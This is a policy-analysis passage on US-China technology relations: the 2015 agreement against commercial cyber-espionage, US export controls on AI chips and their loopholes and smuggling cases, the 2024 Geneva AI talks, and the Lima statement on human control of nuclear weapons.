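In the early 2010s, American officials and security companies accused Chinese military hackers of stealing designs, business plans and other secrets from American companies on a huge scale. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army, the first time it had charged members of a foreign government with this kind of hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers and anyone who profited from their thefts. That summer, just before Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies.

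Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* reports that the two sides settled most of the deal during his visit, two weeks before the summit. An American official credited the charges and the threat of sanctions with persuading China that the complaints were serious. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, found that by mid-October the Treasury had not yet sanctioned anyone under the order.

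Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Each would answer the other's requests for help with hacking cases. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, and a hotline would let officials raise urgent disputes.

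The promise required less of the United States than of China. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the American government did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account only China had to change. In return, China mainly got a successful summit without sanctions. At the same news conference, Xi asked Washington to ease its export controls on civilian technology, but the hacking agreement did not include that. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions.

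The wording also left a lot of room for denial. Ordinary spying on governments remained acceptable, and a government could deny that it had "knowingly" supported a private hacker. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. A hacker's purpose is also hard to prove. If a Chinese hacker copies navigation software from an aerospace company, the data could go to an air force or to a commercial competitor, and investigators may never find out which.

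### How much the hacking fell

The best-known evidence is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, examined activity between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Its data came from its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and detection equipment on customers' networks. It counted a compromise whenever an intruder got into a network remotely, and found 262, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

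Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, read FireEye's monthly figures as showing a drop from sixty compromises in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But most of the decline came before the deal, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

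This timing makes it hard to credit the agreement alone, but American pressure may still have worked, since the first charges against Chinese officers came in May 2014. Xi was also bringing the military's hackers under central control at the time and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends, which may have included hacking for pay. FireEye named these reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure as causes, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Its figures can't show this, because all three happened at about the same time.

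The hacking did not stop after the deal, either. Less than four weeks after the announcement, CrowdStrike, another American security company, published evidence of violations (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the cases it listed from that period, it did not report seeing intruders take trade secrets out of a victim's network, although some had already gathered files to take.

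All of these counts miss intrusions that nobody detected. Segal and Laskai mention that Chinese hackers may have been getting harder to trace. Recorded Future (2023), a company that tracks hacking groups, later found that Chinese state hackers had come to rely on networks that hide where an attack comes from, and on software already on a victim's computers, which leaves fewer traces. Some of the fall in 2014 to 2016 may therefore have been a fall only in hacking that was easy to detect.

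### The American findings of a breach

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although he also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Bing in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. China's foreign ministry said the accusations had no factual basis.

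A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for a group called APT10, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the group broke into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise to it. In 2024 the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* found that China had "even become more aggressive" in stealing technology through hacking.

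The accusers were not neutral. The trade office was arguing for keeping tariffs on Chinese goods, and no court had tested the charges against the two men. The agreement named no judge or inspector whose findings both governments would accept. Still, intelligence officials, prosecutors, an allied government and several private security companies reached much the same conclusion. Most likely, commercial hacking from China fell for a few years, partly because of American pressure, then grew again in a form that was harder to detect.

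Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking returned. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the deal to win diplomatic credit for a change it had already planned, moving the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or China may have kept the promise until it no longer seemed worth keeping. The Trump administration was restricting Chinese investment, shutting out Chinese telecoms companies and imposing tariffs, so keeping the promise no longer protected China from punishment.

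The dates don't fit the second explanation well. The first of those tariffs came in July 2018, but prosecutors had already charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, in November 2017, over hacking that had continued into that year. The use of the Ministry of State Security in the APT10 case fits the first explanation better. Both explanations may be partly right, and a practical lesson of the second is that a threat of punishment can support a rule only if the other side believes it will escape the punishment by complying.

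American restrictions did more damage to the hacking promise than CoCom did to arms control, perhaps because Moscow and Beijing had different reasons to comply. Moscow wanted the hotline and the missile freeze for their own sake, whether or not it could get Western technology. China's main reward for giving up commercial hacking was avoiding sanctions and keeping relations calm, so new American penalties over other issues removed much of its reason to comply.

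### How far the comparisons fit AI

Like the 1963 hotline, the AI alert channel gives each side a way to warn the other but restrains neither. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced the channel before the September 2026 summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. But Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the hotline soon after coming close to nuclear war. Trump and Xi had not been through a comparable AI crisis, so they may have felt less pressure to make the channel work or to follow it with a more demanding agreement.

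SALT I is a poor model for limiting AI capabilities. A missile silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, while a copy of a model's weights can fit on a few portable drives. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so governments would need other ways to check a limit on training.

AI also changes faster than missiles did. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, a 2025 essay for the Stimson Center, contrasts AI's continuous progress with the clear milestones of the space race, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon. The launchers that SALT I counted in 1972 could be counted the same way in 1977, but a cap on computing power could lose much of its effect in five years because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

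The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an advantage over a rule on AI because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and which inspectors can weigh. Inspectors who find uranium missing may still have time to recover it, but once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, anyone can copy them almost for free. A rule to keep dangerous models from terrorists therefore has to work before the first leak.

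Ownership is different too. The American and Soviet governments controlled their nuclear weapons and navies, so they could usually carry out an agreement by giving orders. The private companies that build frontier AI may resist rules that would lose them customers, so each government would need laws or other leverage over them before it could promise much on their behalf. CoCom had a similar problem when governments wanted to restrict computers that companies wanted to sell.

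Private ownership can also make some rules easier to check. If American and Chinese companies promised that their models would refuse to help with biological weapons, researchers in either country could check by sending test requests to the models on sale. Nobody could test the 2015 promise that way, because investigators had to find hidden intruders, work out who employed them and show what the stolen files were for. FireEye suspected that the 72 groups it examined included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and often could not tell whether the Chinese government was directing them.

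A US-China promise not to use AI for commercial hacking would have the same weakness as the 2015 agreement. Although it would be a rule on misuse, each side would gain by secretly breaking it and could blame private hackers if caught. AI could make the problem worse by letting a small group do work that once needed a larger, more noticeable organisation.

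## US controls on chips for China, 2015 to 2024

Between 2015 and 2024, the United States expanded its controls from blocking chip sales to a few named Chinese buyers to blocking sales of whole classes of chips to all of China. It acted alone, unlike CoCom's members, and used the foreign direct product rule to apply the controls to factories abroad.

### Named buyers, 2015 to 2020

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, with Intel processors. American officials believed that China was using such machines in "nuclear explosive activities", according to a much broader rule that BIS wrote seven years later (BIS, 2022). Intel applied for a licence to supply more processors for an upgrade, and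 BIS refused.

China upgraded Tianhe-2 with its own accelerator chips. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took the speed record with processors designed in China. Chinese engineers had been working on that line of processors for years before Intel's application, but the refusal gave Beijing a good reason to keep funding the work.

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had sold American technology to Iran in violation of US sanctions, and told BIS it had disciplined the employees responsible. BIS found that this claim was untrue and in April 2018 barred the company from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. Trump took up the case after Xi appealed to him. BIS lifted the ban in July, in return for a $1 billion fine, another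 $400 million held in reserve and a new board of directors.

Beijing could conclude from this that Washington was able to shut down a large Chinese company in weeks. That May, Xi told scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging. Beijing could also conclude that an American president might trade away an export control.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. It cited criminal charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran, and said the company's activities threatened national security. China's commerce ministry responded by announcing an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers. Huawei could still have its own designs made in Taiwan until BIS applied the product rule to it in 2020, first for chips that Huawei designed and three months later for almost any chip made with American tools. Huawei stockpiled chips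 before the deadline, but its revenue still fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand.

All of these measures depended on identifying the buyer, an approach that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to think could not work in China. Many older controls applied only if the seller knew that a product was going to a weapons programme, and BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made such uses harder to recognise. A university or an internet company might buy a chip and pass it on to the armed forces. If officials could not tell which buyers were dangerous, they could restrict the chip itself, whoever ordered it.

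### Why Washington chose chips

Building a frontier model takes data, methods, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and published methods, and researchers can change jobs. Advanced chips are physical goods that officials can count, and only a few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Pressure on any of these three companies affects every buyer that depends on it.

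The Cairo Review essay traces the controls both to the safety researchers' proposal to restrict compute and to foreign-policy specialists who were looking for "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. According to the essay, former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, brought both ideas into the Biden White House and the Commerce Department.

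Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Its previous aim had been only to stay a couple of generations ahead in sensitive technologies.

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its new rule in narrower terms. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. These are misuses in a broad sense, but by a state, and keeping AI from criminals or terrorists was not among the rule's main reasons.

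The two explanations are only partly compatible. A rule against military use would ideally exempt a hospital or a shopping website, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives no reason to exempt them. BIS chose to control every sale above a technical threshold and to refuse most licences, so in practice the rule served both its stated aim and Sullivan's.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

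The 2022 rule covered chips, the computers that contain them, and parts for any Chinese supercomputer. It also required sellers to get a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made the most advanced processors and memory. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, even with foreign goods. BIS also tightened the product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

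Japan and the Netherlands make much of the chipmaking equipment covered by the US controls, and both introduced their own controls in 2023. The Cairo Review essay describes them as unwilling participants who still object to parts of the American system, such as restrictions on what their own citizens may do.

China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. From August that year it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics that are mainly produced in China.

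BIS required a licence for a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by length stops a company from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed on longer numbers, which chips handle more slowly.

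The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The thousands of chips that train a frontier model constantly send each other partial results, so a chip with a slow link spends more time waiting.

Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training at the time, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, exceeded both by a wide margin. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, which made them legal to sell there.

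The slower link turned out to be a modest handicap. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software written to keep the chips computing while data moved between them.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that chips the rule did not cover could train AI models almost as well as the chips it covered. Its new rule replaced link speed with two other measures.

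Total processing performance, or TPP, is close to the 2022 score with a more exact definition. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the industry counts that step as two operations. The formula is therefore

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits),

added up over all the processing units on the chip. If a chip works with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The A100 performs 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

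Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, excluding any parts made with older kinds of transistor. BIS added it because a company could otherwise sell several small chips that together did the work of one forbidden chip. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100's design into three equal parts. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the 2023 rule would still cover it because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 6.0.

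It sorted data-centre chips into two groups:

- A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China, if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A somewhat weaker chip needed advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object. This group included chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

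The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications.

| Chip | Link speed (GB per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
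| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the threshold of 2,400. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more still required notice if its density reached 3.2, but the H20 is large enough, at 814 square millimetres, to keep its density to 2.9. A chip with the same TPP would have reached the density limit at 740 square millimetres. The H20 is as big as the H100 but has about 15 percent of its processing power.

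By that measure, a Chinese company would need almost seven H20s to replace one H100. But TPP leaves out memory, where the H20 is slightly better than the H100, with 96 gigabytes against 80 and faster access. Memory speed matters more for running a finished model than for training one, because the chip has to read a large share of the model's weights from memory for each new word or piece of a word. BIS also no longer counted the speed of the chip's links, so the H20's ran at the full 900 gigabytes a second. The Cairo Review essay describes the H20 as the last choke point in hardware because it was so useful for running models. Washington restricted it in April 2025.

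The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, because press reports had described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The rule did not restrict renting computing power over the internet, but BIS asked cloud companies for comments on how it might do so. Three days after BIS released the rule, Beijing announced that exports of graphite, an important battery material, would require licences.

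### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TPP does not measure. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made almost all of it. Huawei could design an AI processor and have it made in China, but it still needed HBM from abroad.

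The new measure for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the speed of a stack in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 2 needed a licence, which included every stack then in production. BIS applied the foreign direct product rule, so the Korean companies had to comply too. Memory already packaged with a processor was exempt if the processor was legal, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s containing HBM while Huawei could not buy the same memory for its own chips. BIS said it wanted to slow China's development of both advanced AI for military use and the ability to make the chips at home.

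China reacted faster than it had before, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Within a week, its competition regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia. The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

### Stockpiles

Each new control gave Chinese companies a reason to buy before it took effect. When companies complained that the 2022 rule took effect too suddenly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But BIS took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Reuters reported in August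 2024, four months before the rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM.

These purchases were legal, and they delayed the effect of the controls rather than cancelling it, since stocks run out and chips age. They also make it hard to judge the controls by the models that Chinese developers released in 2024, because many of those models ran on hardware bought before the rules changed.

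### Smuggling and shell companies

The best-documented smuggling case is that of Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice found that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

The Wire China traced one of the orders through court documents. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three, beginning with 32 boards. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu labelled chips for shipment as "adapter modules" and that a prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell with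 "virtually no assets or resources".

Other cases are similar. A company with an innocent name buys the chips, false papers name an acceptable customer, and the goods travel through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say a group in Florida used a company registered as an estate agent to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer business. The Department of Justice accuses him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore, and that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024.

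The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro itself did not face charges (Fortune, 2026). Dennis reports that the company allegedly forwarded $510 million of the servers to China, though the full $2.5 billion is often quoted as the amount smuggled. The group allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

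On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao of financing servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers "with ties to the Chinese military". They also say one of his own companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. If a court accepts these claims, they will count against the Cairo Review essay's argument that Americans fear military use because they misunderstand how China's AI industry works.

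Nvidia is not accused in the case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smuggling was hard to control because the chips probably leaked from a "customer's customer's customer". In another case, involving a planned route through Thailand, Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Some transfers may not require false documents. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

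Dennis adds up four of the cases, including the Supermicro one, to about $974 million. The sum mixes shipments that arrived with some that agents stopped, and in one case it counts payments instead of goods. At about $23,000 a chip, the price in the Lenovo order, it would buy some 42,000 chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 alone. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If that figure is about right, which is very uncertain, prosecutors have found well under a third of the trade.

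Huawei got around the controls through orders placed by another company. In 2024 investigators found that TSMC had made parts for Huawei's Ascend AI processors to fill orders from Sophgo, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List at the time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these parts. They probably added more to China's supply of AI chips than any of the smuggling that prosecutors have described.

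### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics predicted from the start that the controls would build up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it shared the concern about rules that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it then widened the controls.

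There is good evidence for the prediction. Before 2019 Huawei had little reason to use a Chinese factory for its best chips, because TSMC's factories were better. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main processor was made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and was more advanced than many American officials had thought SMIC could produce in quantity. The Cairo Review essay cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole Chinese chip supply chain as proof that Chinese companies are hard to slow down. It also says the controls have cost the global industry hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving Western companies with less to spend on research, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

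Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in May 2015, made self-sufficiency a goal. The controls mainly changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had preferred to buy the best chips available and now had to support local suppliers. That gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality.

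The controls on equipment and memory were meant to stop those chipmakers from taking advantage of their new customers, and by the end of 2024 the controls seem to have had some success. Huawei would probably not have risked ordering millions of parts from TSMC through another company if SMIC could have made enough.

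## The first US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2024

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI despite the chip controls. In the thirteen months after BIS tightened those controls in October 2023, the two governments both signed an international declaration, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations, held one official meeting, and affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Only the nuclear statement came close to being a rule, and it probably didn't require either government to change anything.

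### Declarations that both countries supported

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, shared a stage at the summit with China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, two weeks after her department extended the chip controls. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes China's signature as an early sign that it was willing to discuss AI safety.

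The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China also did not join the governments' statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, although Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the companies' safety pledges there.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American text promoting safe and trustworthy systems. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and Camp and Bachman quote China's ambassador thanking Washington for its "positive role". General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and both texts dealt only with civilian AI. Washington's main theme was safety and Beijing's was access, and each could support the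 other's theme without giving up any of its own plans.

### The Geneva meeting

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that the two governments had not said what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The first meeting took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

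The table is based on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and on the Chinese account, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
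| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| View of world rules | Build a "global consensus" | The United Nations should lead |

Both governments called the talks constructive and said they had compared their approaches to managing AI risks, but they issued no joint statement. The American delegates did not say publicly what misuse they meant. Geopolitechs guessed that they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which American officials often raise with China. If so, they were complaining about the Chinese government's own conduct. Neither government mentioned misuse by criminals or terrorists in its account of the talks, though this is where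 they would have found it easiest to agree.

China's delegates objected to "restrictions and repression", as translated in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). China's foreign ministry had left room for this objection in its agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the topics as AI risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", while the White House had announced talks on risk and safety.

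Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later judged that the Geneva talks produced no significant results. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he also says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work, though he does not name them.

### Why no second meeting followed

MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade.

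The lists of participants only partly support this. Two of the six Chinese bodies deal with foreign policy, but the other four manage science, industry, economic planning and the internet, and the Cyberspace Administration runs China's registration system for AI models. On the American side, Chhabra and Center worked on national security and diplomacy. The Commerce Department took part, but neither government mentioned its AI Safety Institute, the model-testing office that later became CAISI. The lists name organisations and not every attendee, so some experts may have attended. Asia Society concludes that generalists ran the talks on both sides and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, which fits poorly with the lists, since they show no defence officials in either delegation.

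The two sides seem to have come to the meeting with different purposes. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry usually negotiates global rules for AI, but the ministry assigned this meeting to the department that manages relations with the United States. Geopolitechs took this to mean that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of AI safety.

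Another explanation is that the chip controls spoiled the talks. They were certainly a grievance. Geopolitechs, whose author had attended several meetings of American and Chinese experts, reported that the Americans wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger of AI-assisted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts were more worried about China's right to develop AI and how far the export controls would go. Some also thought China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States, which relied on voluntary promises by companies and an executive order that the next president could cancel.

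The chip controls did not make Beijing refuse another meeting. Washington had imposed its main chip rules before Woodside, and Xi agreed to talks anyway. On 27 and 28 August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. Wang told him to stop the "technological suppression of China", but the two also agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Beijing had shown in July that it was willing to break off talks in protest, when it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it announced no such suspension of the AI talks.

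By the end of August, Biden had less than five months left in office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump's new administration showed little interest in restarting the dialogue and concentrated on chips. Center's post at the State Department also ended with the change of government. Asia Society thinks the channel was fragile because it did not belong to any agency with technical skill and authority over frontier models.

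The US presidential transition is therefore the most likely reason the second round never happened. The chip dispute and the choice of delegates better explain why the first round achieved so little, and perhaps why neither side hurried to arrange another. The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### What the two countries had already written

The delegates in Geneva had more in common than their public accounts suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) draws on 44 documents on AI, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024, a month before the meeting. They include regulations, technical standards, company reports and draft laws by Chinese scholars. The paper leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people.

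They read every document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" if the passages agreed with important differences, and "weak" if they mostly differed.

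| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
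| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is mostly about making AI products work properly. Misuse belongs mainly under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was moderate. For example, both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but in different ways. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help a weapons maker than the internet already did. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for dangerous chemistry as a kind of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass that test by refusing to print certain text and still be useful to someone planning an attack.

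Siddiqui and colleagues found more common ground on protecting model weights from theft. They recommended that the governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Bessent announced a similar agenda in May 2026.

Their comparison has some weaknesses. They did not measure how consistently different researchers labelled the same passage. Company papers make up 13 of the 30 Chinese documents and may not reflect what the government thinks. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two governments can express concern about the same danger in their own documents and still refuse a common rule, especially if one suspects the other of wanting to slow it down.

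### The Lima statement

American officials were already seeking an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons before the Woodside summit. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In June 2023 Sullivan suggested that other nuclear powers accept "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment", as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported.

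China was cautious about international statements on military AI. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and many other countries in a general call for responsible military AI. But that November it declined to endorse the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which asks countries to keep such systems accountable and within international law. Fifty-five countries have endorsed the declaration. At a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, China also declined to endorse a text that called for human control over nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman suggest that Beijing may have been reluctant to limit its military options.

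On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". When a reporter asked why China's position had changed since Seoul, Sullivan declined to speculate and said only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

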